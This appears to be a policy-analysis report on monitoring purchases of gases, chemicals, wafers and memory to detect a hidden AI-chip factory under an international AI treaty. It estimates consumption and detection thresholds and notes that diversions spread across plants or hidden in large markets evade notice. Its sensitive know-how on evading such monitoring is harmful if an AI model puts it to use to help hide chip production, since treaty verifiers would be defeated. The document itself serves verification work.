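# How Display, Solar, Legacy-Chip and MEMS Production Could Mask Materials and Tools Diverted to a Hidden AI Chip Factory

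## What a chip factory buys, and why a treaty would watch it

A treaty that limits or tracks AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, works only if other governments would notice a secret chip factory. One proposed way to check compliance is input monitoring, in which inspectors would look for the purchases such a factory has to make. A chip factory, or *fab*, must buy gases, acids, machines and wafers (the thin silicon discs on which chips are made) for as long as it runs. But makers of displays, solar cells, older chips and tiny sensors buy most of the same goods, so a hidden fab's orders might go unnoticed among theirs.

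A *hidden fab* can be an undeclared plant or an undeclared production line inside a plant that inspectors already know about. It would make leading-edge logic chips, which are processors made with the densest manufacturing processes, roughly 7 nanometres (nm) and below. These figures name generations of technology and no longer measure any particular part of the chip. Legacy chips come from older processes, usually 28 nm and above.

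### One turn of the cycle

Chipmakers build a circuit in layers, repeating roughly the same steps for each one. A leading-edge processor goes through these steps several dozen times over about three months.

The loop starts when a machine deposits a film on the wafer. Some machines hold the wafer in a vacuum chamber and let in gases that react to leave a solid layer, sometimes only a few nanometres thick. Silane or disilane leaves silicon, tungsten hexafluoride leaves tungsten, and nitrous oxide supplies the oxygen for silicon oxide. Other machines knock metal atoms off a solid block, called a sputtering target, and let them settle on the wafer. Deposits also build up on the chamber walls and would eventually flake off and ruin wafers, so operators regularly flush the chamber with a fluorine-bearing gas such as nitrogen trifluoride. Heat or a plasma (a gas with so much energy that its molecules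 break up) splits fluorine atoms from this gas, and the fluorine turns the deposits into a vapour that pumps remove. A large part of the fluorinated gas that a fab buys goes to cleaning chambers rather than processing wafers.

Next, a machine spins photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, across the film and bakes it dry. A lithography tool then projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries one layer of one chip design. Ordinary ultraviolet light is enough for coarse layers. For finer ones, fabs use DUV immersion lithography, which sends 193 nm light through a film of water, and for the densest logic and some memory they use EUV lithography, with 13.5 nm light. Fabs can also print very fine features through multi-patterning, which repeats exposure, deposition and etching for a single layer and uses more gas, resist and machine time per wafer. After exposure, a developer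 solution dissolves part of the resist and leaves a stencil.

The fab then etches the stencil's pattern into the film. Plasma again breaks up a gas, this time carbon tetrafluoride, sulphur hexafluoride or one of many related gases, and the fragments eat away the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. Another plasma strips off the leftover resist. The fab then cleans the wafer with sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonia, hydrofluoric acid and large amounts of ultrapure water, and sends it back for its next film. Between some cycles, the fab also fires atoms of other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts, heats the wafer to repair the damage, and polishes it flat with an abrasive slurry.

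For a verifier, it matters whether a fab uses up an input or keeps it. A fab must constantly reorder gases, chemicals, resist and wafers, in amounts that rise with *wafer starts*, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. A tool lasts for years, so a fab buys it once and then buys spare parts and servicing for it. Masks fall in between, because a fab needs a set for each chip design but can reuse that set over many wafers.

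### Four industries that run the same steps

Display factories make screens for phones, monitors and televisions by building thin-film transistors on large sheets of glass. They run the full cycle of steps used to make chips, but with much coarser features, so they also buy deposition, etching and chamber-cleaning gases, photoresist and wet chemicals. They don't buy silicon wafers because they build on glass.

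Solar factories turn silicon wafers into cells that convert light into electricity. They share deposition, chamber-cleaning and wet-chemical steps with chip factories, but most print the metal contacts directly onto the cells and so need no photoresist, mask or lithography tool.

Legacy-chip fabs make microcontrollers, power-management chips, display drivers and many other parts for cars, appliances and machinery. They run every step of the loop on silicon wafers, but fewer times than a leading-edge fab does, and the more advanced ones own DUV immersion tools.

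Microelectromechanical systems (MEMS) factories etch silicon into devices with tiny moving parts, such as phone accelerometers and microphones. They too run the full loop, with coarse lithography and a lot of deep plasma etching.

Climate accounting offers some independent evidence of how close these industries are. *Electronics Industry Emissions* (Beu, Raoux and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the UN climate panel's greenhouse-gas guidelines, treats semiconductors, MEMS, solar cells and displays as branches of one industry. It lists thirteen fluorinated gases and their two main uses, etching and chamber cleaning. Under certain conditions it lets MEMS makers use chipmakers' default emission factors, while display and solar factories have their own. ISO's *Stationary source emissions* (2024), an international standard for measuring such emissions, also covers all four industries together.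 This evidence concerns only greenhouse gases, and it shows which industries overlap but not how much each one buys.

### Why an undeclared fab matters

Treaty designers focus on chips because inspectors can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete draft treaty, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would also bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored data centres. The H100 is an AI processor from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take two years to reach the limit, which is one reason the draft allows unmonitored clusters of that size. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 undeclared H100s working together would reach it in a little over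 a day.

Finding such a cluster once it exists may be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, largely by their cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a shipping container and looks ordinary from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them.

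Tracking chips from the point of manufacture looks easier than finding them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) prefers this approach to hunting for secret data centres, partly because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the cutting-edge chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise considers new production considerably easier to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed. The approach assumes that verifiers know every factory, since chips from an undeclared fab would never be registered.

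Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker reports that these weapons programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb.

### Proposals to watch what fabs buy

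Baker also sketches how verifiers could use purchasing data to detect secret chip production, and says this is an illustration, not a policy suggestion. A state might make secret chips at a declared fab by under-reporting its output or by running undeclared machines there. In either case, inspectors would check the fab's procurement for materials or machines missing from its declarations. If a state built a fab and never declared it, inspectors would have no buyer to audit, so they would search fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases. They would also use satellites and other intelligence to spot construction, and challenge inspections to settle suspicions about a particular site.

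Searching suppliers' sales records is much harder than checking a declared leading-edge fab, where an auditor can compare the gas delivered with the wafers processed. A supplier's records list sales to hundreds of customers, most of whom have an ordinary reason to buy. *Diversion*, which means moving an input from its declared use to an undeclared one, may not appear in those records at all, because the original sale was to a real customer. Baker thinks a combination of measures could catch at least 90% of attempts to get chips to undeclared locations, but gives no figure for purchasing data alone.

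Customs records are another possible source. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching them for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment and raw materials. Their example is a surge in imports of advanced processors far beyond what a region's declared facilities are known to need. Using the same test for gases or wafers would require a good estimate of how much every display, solar and legacy-chip factory in the region needs. It would also miss goods that a country both makes and uses at home, since these don't pass through customs.

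The proposals also differ on which goods to monitor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends controls on equipment and materials for advanced chips, such as EUV machines and silicon wafers. Monitoring these two goods would be very different, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines, while every chipmaker buys wafers.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go into the most detail. They propose an international registry in three tiers:

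- major tools and design software, including EUV systems, their optics and lasers, and inspection equipment;
- components and consumables, including EUV masks, very pure process gases such as tungsten hexafluoride and disilane, specialty photoresists, and quartz and silicon carbide parts for process chambers;
- equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

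Firms would declare what they hold and transfer, auditors would check the records, and a mismatch could lead to penalties. The middle tier includes both EUV masks, which only an EUV fab can use, and tungsten hexafluoride, which makers of memory and older chips also buy. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not rank the items by how many other industries need them.

Scher and Thiergart raise that issue in a single line of a long catalogue of verification mechanisms. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and component parts as medium and expect it to take one to three years to prepare. They rate the feasibility of fab inspections and general intelligence gathering as high, with less than a year of preparation. They question whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI for tracking to make sense, and they leave the details to future work. An input's *specificity* can be measured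 as the share of its total use that goes to leading-edge logic.

Article VI of the draft agreement would require monitoring of chip production facilities and "key inputs to chip production", coordinated by a technical body, so that no unmonitored supply chain can form. The drafters' notes suggest starting with processor fabrication, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Annexes would contain the precise definitions and monitoring methods.

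Under the article, transfers of equipment for making AI chips would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, even between member states, while equipment for other chips could move freely between members. The draft agreement defines AI chip equipment by its use, and includes lithography, deposition and etching tools. The restriction would therefore cover a deposition machine bound for an AI chip line but not an identical one bound for a 28 nm fab, so someone would have to check where each machine ended up.

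### The case that nobody can hide a fab

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because they would have to be too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret, and that regulation with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. The industry's concentration supports both views. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. The draft agreement makes the same point about concentration, but adds that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

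The argument is plausible for a plant that a state secretly builds from scratch, though Koopmanschap and Barten offer no calculation to support it. It is weaker for an undeclared line inside a legacy fab, which would already have a cleanroom, a power supply, trained staff and a believable reason to order supplies. A hidden fab also would not have to make the most advanced chips, since a larger number of slower chips can provide the same amount of computing.

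Koopmanschap and Barten expect the obstacle to weaken as developers need less computing power to reach a dangerous capability. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would, in three years, take about 370 at the low end of that range and less than one at the high end. The draft agreement would restrict AI research, which should slow the decline, but nobody knows by how much.

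Koopmanschap and Barten reply that even then, fabs would remain larger and easier to find than data centres, which verifiers must also look for, so the search for data centres would fail first. But they also point out that verifiers need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, provided that no new chips reach unmonitored sites afterwards, a condition that a hidden fab would break.

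Whether purchases could expose a hidden fab depends on *background demand*, which is everyone else's legitimate purchases of an input. The larger and less predictable that demand is, the higher the *detection threshold*, which is the smallest diversion that a monitoring system would notice with a stated probability and false-alarm rate. But a fab needs all of its essential inputs, so a verifier might need only one whose threshold is below the amount the fab consumes. The question is therefore how much diversion ordinary demand can hide, and for which inputs.

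## How much a hidden AI chip fab would consume

A fab's purchases depend mainly on how many wafers it processes. That number depends on how many chips its owner wants and what fraction of the chips work.

### From chips to wafers

A *die* is the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip. AI chips, also called accelerators, have some of the largest dies in the industry, at about 800 mm². That is close to the largest area a lithography tool can print in one exposure.

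A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², which would hold 88 such dies if none were lost at the edge. For a round wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The second term removes the rectangles that the edge cuts off. The formula gives 65 dies for the whole wafer and 62 if the outer 3 mm is unusable. Saw lines between the dies take up a little more area, so 60 is a reasonable round number.

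Many of those 60 will not work, because a single speck of dust or a broken line can ruin a chip. The share that works is called the *yield*, and larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Murphy's model, a standard formula, estimates yield from the die area A and the number of defects per unit of area, D:

yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) applies this model to AI processors with 0.1 defects per cm². For an 800 mm² die on which any defect is fatal, that gives a yield of 47%, so 50% is a fair baseline. By the same formula, 0.24 defects per cm² would give a yield of 20%, and 0.03 would give 80%. Chipmakers can also raise the yield by including spare circuits in a die and switching off faulty ones. A hidden fab with inexperienced staff or improvised tools would probably start nearer the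 bottom of this range.

At 50% yield, each wafer gives 30 good dies, so a million dies a year require about 33,000 wafers, or 2,800 wafer starts a month. Many recent accelerators join two large dies in one package, so a million of them would require twice as many wafers.

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for one million dies | Monthly starts for one million single-die accelerators a year | Monthly starts for one million two-die accelerators a year |
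|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 83,000 | 6,900 | 13,900 |
| 50% | 30 | 33,000 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| 80% | 48 | 21,000 | 1,700 | 3,500 |

These figures leave out losses during packaging, when the maker joins the processor dies to their memory. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* assumes that 99% of attachments succeed and that a failure destroys everything already in the package. About 90% of packages with two processor dies and eight memory stacks would survive, so the fab would need roughly a tenth more wafers.

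An industry estimate suggests that the baseline may be optimistic. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 437,000 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI chips, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, or between six and seven per wafer. Each Rubin has two large dies, so the baseline here would give 15 per wafer. Other chips that Rubin systems need from the same process, including central processors and network switches, may explain part of the gap. At the paper's implied rate, making a million two-die accelerators a year would take about 13,000 wafer starts a month, close to the 20% row of the table.

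An older process would also require more wafers, because each die would be slower. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7 nm process, has almost the same die area as the newer H100 but about a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The A100's 12 nm predecessor, the V100, has about an eighth of the H100's speed. At 50% yield, matching a million H100s would take 8,800 wafer starts a month with A100-class dies and 22,000 with V100-class dies. Some of the improvement between these chips came from better design, so a modern design on an old process would need fewer wafers than these figures suggest. A state using older tools would still have to buy wafers, gases and chemicals for a much larger plant.

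### Two reference plants

Two hypothetical hidden fabs, the *reference plants*, can represent this range. The smaller starts 3,000 wafers a month and the larger 10,000, all 300 mm in diameter.

| | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafer starts per year | 36,000 | 120,000 |
| Wafer area per year | about 2,500 m² | about 8,500 m² |
| Good 800 mm² dies per year at 50% yield | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |
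| The same at 20% and 80% yield | 0.4 and 1.7 million | 1.4 and 5.8 million |

The smaller plant matches the baseline of a million dies a year. The larger one could make a similar amount of computing power with a 7 nm process, or with a modern process and poor yields. Both would also need some extra wafers to test and adjust their machines.

A plant smaller than either of these might still matter for a treaty. About 330 wafers would yield 10,000 H100s, which could reach the draft agreement's training limit in a little over a day. The smaller plant would start that many wafers in three or four days. A line starting 300 wafers a month would make more than 100,000 good dies a year and require about a tenth of the smaller plant's purchases.

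Running such a small line would be expensive. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental effects, wafer processing takes more than 50 types of equipment. Even a small fab needs at least one machine of nearly every type, and many of those machines would sit idle most of the day. A commercial firm would avoid that cost, but a government that wants a few thousand secret chips might accept it.

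### Why each added layer raises consumption

The simplest way to estimate a fab's consumption is to add up what each step uses. If a wafer goes through one kind of step n times and each pass uses an amount u of some input, the wafer needs n × u of that input, plus whatever the other kinds of step use. Each extra patterned layer requires another pass through the production cycle.

Wafer processing takes far more steps than it used to. Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues (2008), in *A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing*, modelled a 130 nm processor similar to Intel's Pentium 4. Its wafers went through 195 steps. *Expert Assessment* puts wafer processing today at more than 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals. The two sources may define a step differently, but their counts suggest roughly a fivefold increase.

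*Reducing the Environmental Impact of Wet Chemical Processes for Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Gocyla, Boakes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend, using a virtual fab model from imec, a Belgian research centre that runs its own pilot chip line. In the model, greenhouse-gas emissions per wafer rise from the 90 nm generation to A14, a future generation beyond 2 nm, because processes become longer and machines use more energy. Lithography accounts for 5–9% of those emissions down to 7 nm, then jumps to 16% at 5 nm and about 22% at 3 nm, as EUV machines take over the finest layers. A fab that makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines needs more multi-patterning.

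Use of some inputs grows more slowly than the number of steps. The amount of nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) needed to clean the chambers depends on how much film the machines deposit. Newer chips have more films, but many are thinner. Between the 130 nm and 45 nm generations, NF₃ use per logic wafer rose by only about a fifth, from roughly 150 to 180 grams, while silane use rose by about 40%.

### What one wafer uses

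The best recent data are for electricity. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power*, a chapter of its 2025 sustainability report, reports average consumption of 34.7 kWh per mask layer on a 300 mm wafer. A mask layer is one pattern printed from one mask. Leading-edge logic has perhaps 60 to 100 layers, so a wafer with 80 would take about 2,800 kWh.

TSMC's total electricity use gives a rough check. The company consumed about 25,550 GWh in 2024, and the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) puts its capacity that year at more than 16 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers, which works out to about 1,600 kWh per wafer. That average includes many older, simpler chips and counts unused capacity, so a higher figure for leading-edge wafers makes sense. Krishnan and colleagues' 130 nm wafer took 7,100 megajoules of primary energy to process. If power stations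 turn about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, that is around 660 kWh, less than a quarter of the modern leading-edge estimate.

A small fab would probably use more electricity per wafer than TSMC does. Krishnan and colleagues attribute about a third of a fab's electricity use to the building and its services, such as cleanroom air, cooling and water purification, and much of that load continues when machines are idle. TSMC's electricity use per mask layer rose from 25.9 kWh in 2021 to 40.5 kWh in 2023, a weak year for the chip industry, and has since fallen. Fabs running below capacity are a likely reason for the rise, although the shift to newer processes must also have contributed.

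Water use per wafer is harder to estimate. *Expert Assessment* gives an upper figure of 38 million litres a day for a single large fab, but not how many wafers that fab makes. If it starts 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, each takes about 12,000 to 23,000 litres. Most of the purified water goes to wet cleaning and polishing. In Gocyla and colleagues' model, wet cleaning uses 28–49% of it and polishing uses 31–48%, depending on the process generation.

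Gocyla and colleagues also measured the hydrofluoric acid and tap water used to clean the backs of 300 mm wafers with ozonated water and dilute hydrofluoric acid on imec's pilot line. The conventional method used 9.3 grams of acid and 3.2 litres of water per clean, and a newer method used 3.8 grams and 2.2 litres. They assume a 28 nm logic wafer needs 46 such cleans, so backside cleaning alone would use 0.17 to 0.43 kg of acid and 100 to 150 litres of water per wafer. These are minimum figures, since fabs also use hydrofluoric acid to etch oxide films and to clean the front of the wafer.

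For the other gases and chemicals, detailed public figures are much older. At 45 nm, the leading edge of about 2010, one 300 mm logic wafer took roughly:

- 180 grams of NF₃ and 17 grams of silane;
- 1 kg of solvents for photoresist and related coatings, which make up most of what a resist supplier delivers;
- 35 grams of tetramethylammonium hydroxide, the active ingredient in developer, which makes about 1.5 kg of solution at the usual strength of 2.38%;
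- 250 kg of sulphuric acid.

These amounts come from process recipes and equipment measurements, so they exclude gas left in returned cylinders, chemicals that expire and batches that fail inspection. A fab would therefore order somewhat more than it uses on wafers.

The figure of 250 kg of sulphuric acid per wafer is probably far more than a fab buys. At that rate, TSMC's capacity of 16 million wafers would require about 4 million tonnes of new acid a year, which is hard to believe. Fabs often use the same acid bath for many wafers, so adding up each step's needs can count the same acid several times. If, for illustration, each litre were used ten times, a fab would buy about 25 kg per wafer. An auditor would need to know how a particular fab reuses its acid before comparing its orders with its output.

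### Why emissions are a poor substitute for purchase records

Many fabs publish their greenhouse-gas emissions but not their gas purchases. A verifier would find it hard to estimate purchases from emissions because a fab destroys most of the gas it buys. Beu and colleagues explain that emissions of fluorinated gases come mainly from the gas that does not break down in the machine. Equipment on the exhaust then destroys most of what is left, and TSMC reports that this removes 96% of its fluorinated gases. At 45 nm, with such equipment running, less than half a gram of NF₃ reached the air for every 180 grams used.

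A small error in the assumed destruction rate therefore causes a large error in the estimate. If equipment destroys 99% of the gas instead of 96%, emissions fall by three-quarters while purchases stay the same. Shi, Wang and Xia tested exhaust equipment for their study of Shanghai's chip industry in 2022. Emissions calculated from their measurements were 7.4 to 23 times as high as those calculated from the UN climate panel's default rates. They also calculated how much gas fabs use by wafer size and type of process. Such coefficients would be more useful to a verifier than emissions totals.

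### Yearly needs of the two plants

The table below shows each plant's yearly consumption, calculated by multiplying consumption per wafer by yearly wafer starts. For NF₃, silane, resist and developer, the low end assumes that consumption per wafer has not changed since the 45 nm generation. The high end is five times as large. That factor matches the growth in the number of steps since 130 nm, so it probably overstates the growth since 45 nm.

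| Input | Use per wafer | Smaller plant, per year | Larger plant, per year | Age and quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | 0.071 m² | 2,500 m² | 8,500 m² | Follows from plant size; excludes test wafers |
| NF₃ | 0.18–0.9 kg | 6–32 tonnes | 21–106 tonnes | About 2010, scaled up |
| Silane | 17–84 g | 0.6–3 tonnes | 2–10 tonnes | About 2010, scaled up |
| Hydrofluoric acid | at least 0.17–0.43 kg | at least 6–15 tonnes | at least 21–51 tonnes | Published 2026; 28 nm, backside cleaning only |
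| Sulphuric acid | 25–250 kg | 900–9,000 tonnes | 3,000–30,000 tonnes | About 2010; low end assumes tenfold reuse |
| Photoresist and related solvents | 1–5 kg | 34–170 tonnes | 110–570 tonnes | About 2010, scaled up |
| Developer solution | 1.5–7.4 kg | 53–270 tonnes | 180–890 tonnes | About 2010, scaled up |
| Water | 12–23 m³ | 0.4–0.8 million m³ | 1.4–2.8 million m³ | 2024; upper figure for a large fab, scaled down |
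| Electricity | 2,100–3,500 kWh | 75–125 GWh | 250–420 GWh | 2025; company average for 60–100 mask layers |

Most of the ranges span a factor of five or more, and they don't include the uncertainty about yield. A plant with a 20% yield buys two and a half times as much material per good chip as one with a 50% yield. A verifier who started from a suspected number of chips would have to allow for both uncertainties.

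Some of these quantities are small by industrial standards. The smaller plant would need at most about 3 tonnes of silane a year, and perhaps less than one. Krishnan and colleagues estimated that the specialty chemicals for their 130 nm wafer cost $124 in 1997 prices, or about $4.5 million a year for 36,000 wafers. Even five times that amount would be a small expense for a government, and few customs or tax officials would find it unusual.

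Electricity and water are different because a plant draws them at one site every day. The smaller plant would need a steady 9 to 14 megawatts and the larger one 29 to 48, both well within the range of ordinary factories. The finished chips would draw far more, since a million H100-class accelerators at 700 watts each need about 700 megawatts before cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fabs to remain easier to find than data centres, but by electricity use alone the data centres would be easier to find, unless their owner spread them across many sites.

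### Memory needs more wafers than logic does

Most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce in separate fabs on a different process. None of the table's figures include it.

Memory makers publish few figures on wafer use, so this estimate is rough. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses an average density of 1.88 gigabytes per cm² for DRAM, ordinary computer memory, made between 2015 and 2021. The H100's 80 gigabytes would occupy 43 cm² at that density. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, which raises the area to 128 cm², or 0.18 of a wafer.

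The smaller plant's 1.1 million dies a year would therefore need about 195,000 memory wafers, or 16,000 starts a month, which is more than five memory wafers for every logic wafer. Current memory is denser than the 2015–2021 average. If it holds twice as much per cm², the plant would need about 8,000 memory wafer starts a month, still well above the 3,000 for logic. The larger plant would need between 27,000 and 54,000 memory wafer starts a month.

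The number of wafers needed for memory is also growing. Morand and colleagues found that memory on Nvidia's workstation graphics cards has grown by around 30% a year since 2013, though higher memory density offsets much of the added wafer demand. HBM already needs more wafers than conventional DRAM for the same capacity, and Chiam and colleagues expect the gap to widen to almost four times with the generation that arrives in 2026.

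A state with a hidden logic fab would therefore have to build a second, larger hidden fab for memory, obtain HBM from existing makers, or design its accelerators around slower, more common memory. Diverted HBM might not stand out by volume alone. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026. The smaller plant's chips would take about 2% of that, and the larger plant's about 7%. But only three firms make HBM, so a verifier would have far fewer sales records to check than for sulphuric acid or silane.

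## How large a diversion can go unnoticed in a large market

The smaller reference plant would use 6 to 32 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride a year. To judge whether a purchase of that size would stand out, a verifier can use arithmetic that nuclear inspectors developed decades ago for a similar problem.

### The threshold formula

At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors add up what came in, subtract what went out and what is still in stock, and call the remainder *material unaccounted for*. Every measurement has some error, so the remainder is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the formula that the International Atomic Energy Agency once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect, which is the amount of plutonium passing through the plant times the relative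 measurement error times 3.29. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, assuming a 1% error, and got 246 kg of plutonium a year, more than 30 times the 8 kg that the agency treats as a significant quantity.

The same reasoning works for a market. A verifier estimates a year's background demand, B, and compares it with what suppliers sold. If the estimate's relative error follows a bell curve with standard deviation r, true demand lies within rB of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

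The verifier then has to decide how large a surplus should raise an alarm. On a bell curve, chance alone produces a surplus above 1.645 × r × B in 5% of cases, so an alarm at that level has a 5% false-alarm rate. A diversion of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because other errors are as likely to lower the total as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the diversion must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 × r × B. In general:

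detection threshold = (z for false alarms + z for detection) × r × B

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to each chosen probability. With 5% false alarms and 95% detection, the threshold is 3.29 × r × B.

Suppose a market consumes 10,000 tonnes of a gas each year. If the verifier can predict demand to within 5%, the threshold is 1,645 tonnes. With a 1% error, the threshold falls to 329 tonnes, which is still ten times the smaller reference plant's maximum use. To detect 32 tonnes, the verifier would need to predict demand to within 0.1%.

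A diversion below the threshold still has some chance of setting off the alarm. That chance depends on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, d, which is the size of the diversion divided by r × B. The threshold corresponds to d = 3.29. In the invented market with a 5% error, a 32-tonne diversion gives d = 0.064 and a detection probability of about 6%. The alarm would go off 5% of the time with no diversion, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

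The bell curve is an optimistic assumption for markets. Measurement errors in a plant have many small, separate causes that tend to average out, whereas a boom or shortage changes thousands of orders at once. Large surprises are therefore more common than the formula implies, so a real system would need a higher alarm level to keep false alarms at 5%.

### Where the error comes from

Some of the error comes from the measurements themselves. eCFR's *Monitoring and QA/QC requirements*, a section of US federal regulations, describes how fabs track fluorinated gases for climate reporting. Returned cylinders always have some gas left in them. Fabs estimate the amount from the pressure or weight at which they normally change cylinders, and weigh or pressure-test an individual cylinder only if it was changed at an unusual point, which for large containers means more than 20% away from normal.

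Each fab must also show that its model of gas use is accurate by comparing modelled with actual consumption of its most-used gas over at least 30 days. The two may differ by up to 20%. A verifier would need a similar model to judge whether a fab's purchases fit its declared production. Many fabs' models are probably more accurate than the law requires, but the 20% limit is one of the few public benchmarks for r in a single plant.

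Stocks are another source of error. Under the eCFR, a fab calculates its yearly consumption of each gas as:

consumption = opening stock − closing stock + acquisitions − disbursements

Disbursements include gas that goes back to the supplier in used cylinders. The fab counts containers in use as full at both stocktakes, even if they are nearly empty, which causes a small error. Unreported stocks at a fab or distributor would cause a much larger one. Gas drawn from these stocks would make purchases look too low for a while, and gas added to them would look like a diversion.

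Firms also buy ahead of need when they expect a shortage or a price rise. If every user in a market added one month's supply to its stocks, purchases that year would be 8% higher than consumption. The following year, purchases might be 8% lower than consumption as firms used up the extra stock.

Changes in yield matter if the verifier estimates demand from the number of finished chips. A fab whose yield drops from 50% to 45% needs 11% more wafers for the same output, along with the gases and chemicals to process them. New recipes have a similar effect by changing how much gas each wafer needs.

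Growth may be the hardest of these to predict. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, Korean factories for common types of memory could process the equivalent of 4.58 million 200 mm wafers a month in 2025, and firms were planning or building capacity for another 2.36 million. If a tenth of the new capacity opened a year earlier than a verifier expected, these factories' demand for inputs would be about 5% above the forecast.

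When errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose measurement contributes 1%, unreported stocks and changing yields 2% each, and growth and early purchases 3% each. The total is then 5.2%. Perfect measurement would reduce it only to 5.1%, so better information about stocks and factory openings would help this verifier much more than better scales and flow meters.

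### National totals and plant accounts

The threshold rises in proportion to B, so the same diversion is much easier to see in a small account than in a large one. The table compares the invented 10,000-tonne market with a single plant that uses 100 tonnes a year.

| Relative error r | Threshold as a share of demand | Threshold in the 10,000-tonne market | Threshold in the 100-tonne plant |
|---|---|---|---|
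| 0.1% | 0.3% | 33 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| 1% | 3.3% | 329 tonnes | 3.3 tonnes |
| 5% | 16% | 1,645 tonnes | 16 tonnes |
| 10% | 33% | 3,290 tonnes | 33 tonnes |
| 20% | 66% | 6,580 tonnes | 66 tonnes |

If someone diverts 30 tonnes a year through this plant, an inspector who can predict its needs to within 5% would almost certainly notice, but an analyst with only national figures of the same accuracy would see nothing unusual. The inspector would probably miss the diversion too if the error were 20%, the largest discrepancy that the American rules allow. If that limit is closer to two standard deviations than to one, r is about 10% and the threshold for reliable detection is 33 tonnes, slightly more than the amount diverted.

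Plant accounts can also improve the national estimate. Suppose the market consists of 100 such plants, each with an independent error of 5 tonnes. The errors partly cancel, so the error in the total is only 50 tonnes, or 0.5% of the market, and the threshold for the whole market falls from 1,645 tonnes to 165 tonnes. The improvement disappears if the plants share the same error, for instance because they all use a new process whose gas needs the verifier has underestimated.

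Separate accounts work best when the whole diversion passes through one plant. If the same 30 tonnes came equally from all 100 plants, each would lose 0.3 tonnes, far too little to notice. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, nuclear accounting software documentation from the US government laboratory Sandia, describes research on this problem by Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech. They found that dividing a facility into smaller accounting areas does not improve detection of a loss spread over several areas, and may weaken it. Smaller areas do help inspectors locate a loss. A verifier would therefore want to test both each plant's account and the sum of all the accounts.

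An undeclared fab would still have no account of its own, so its purchases could show up only in its suppliers' records, as a surplus at a declared customer, or in the market total. A diversion would have to be larger to be noticed in the market total than in either of the other two.

### Slow diversion

A hidden fab would need gas every month for years. A verifier could detect this steady diversion more easily over time, because it adds up faster than random errors do.

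Suppose the 100-tonne plant loses 1.5 tonnes of gas a month, or 18 tonnes a year, to a hidden production line. The verifier's monthly estimate of the plant's needs has an error of 1.5 tonnes, so d is 1 in a single month. After n months, the missing gas has grown by a factor of n, but the total error has grown only by a factor of √n because independent errors partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio of the running total is therefore √n, which reaches 2 after four months and passes 3.29 after eleven.

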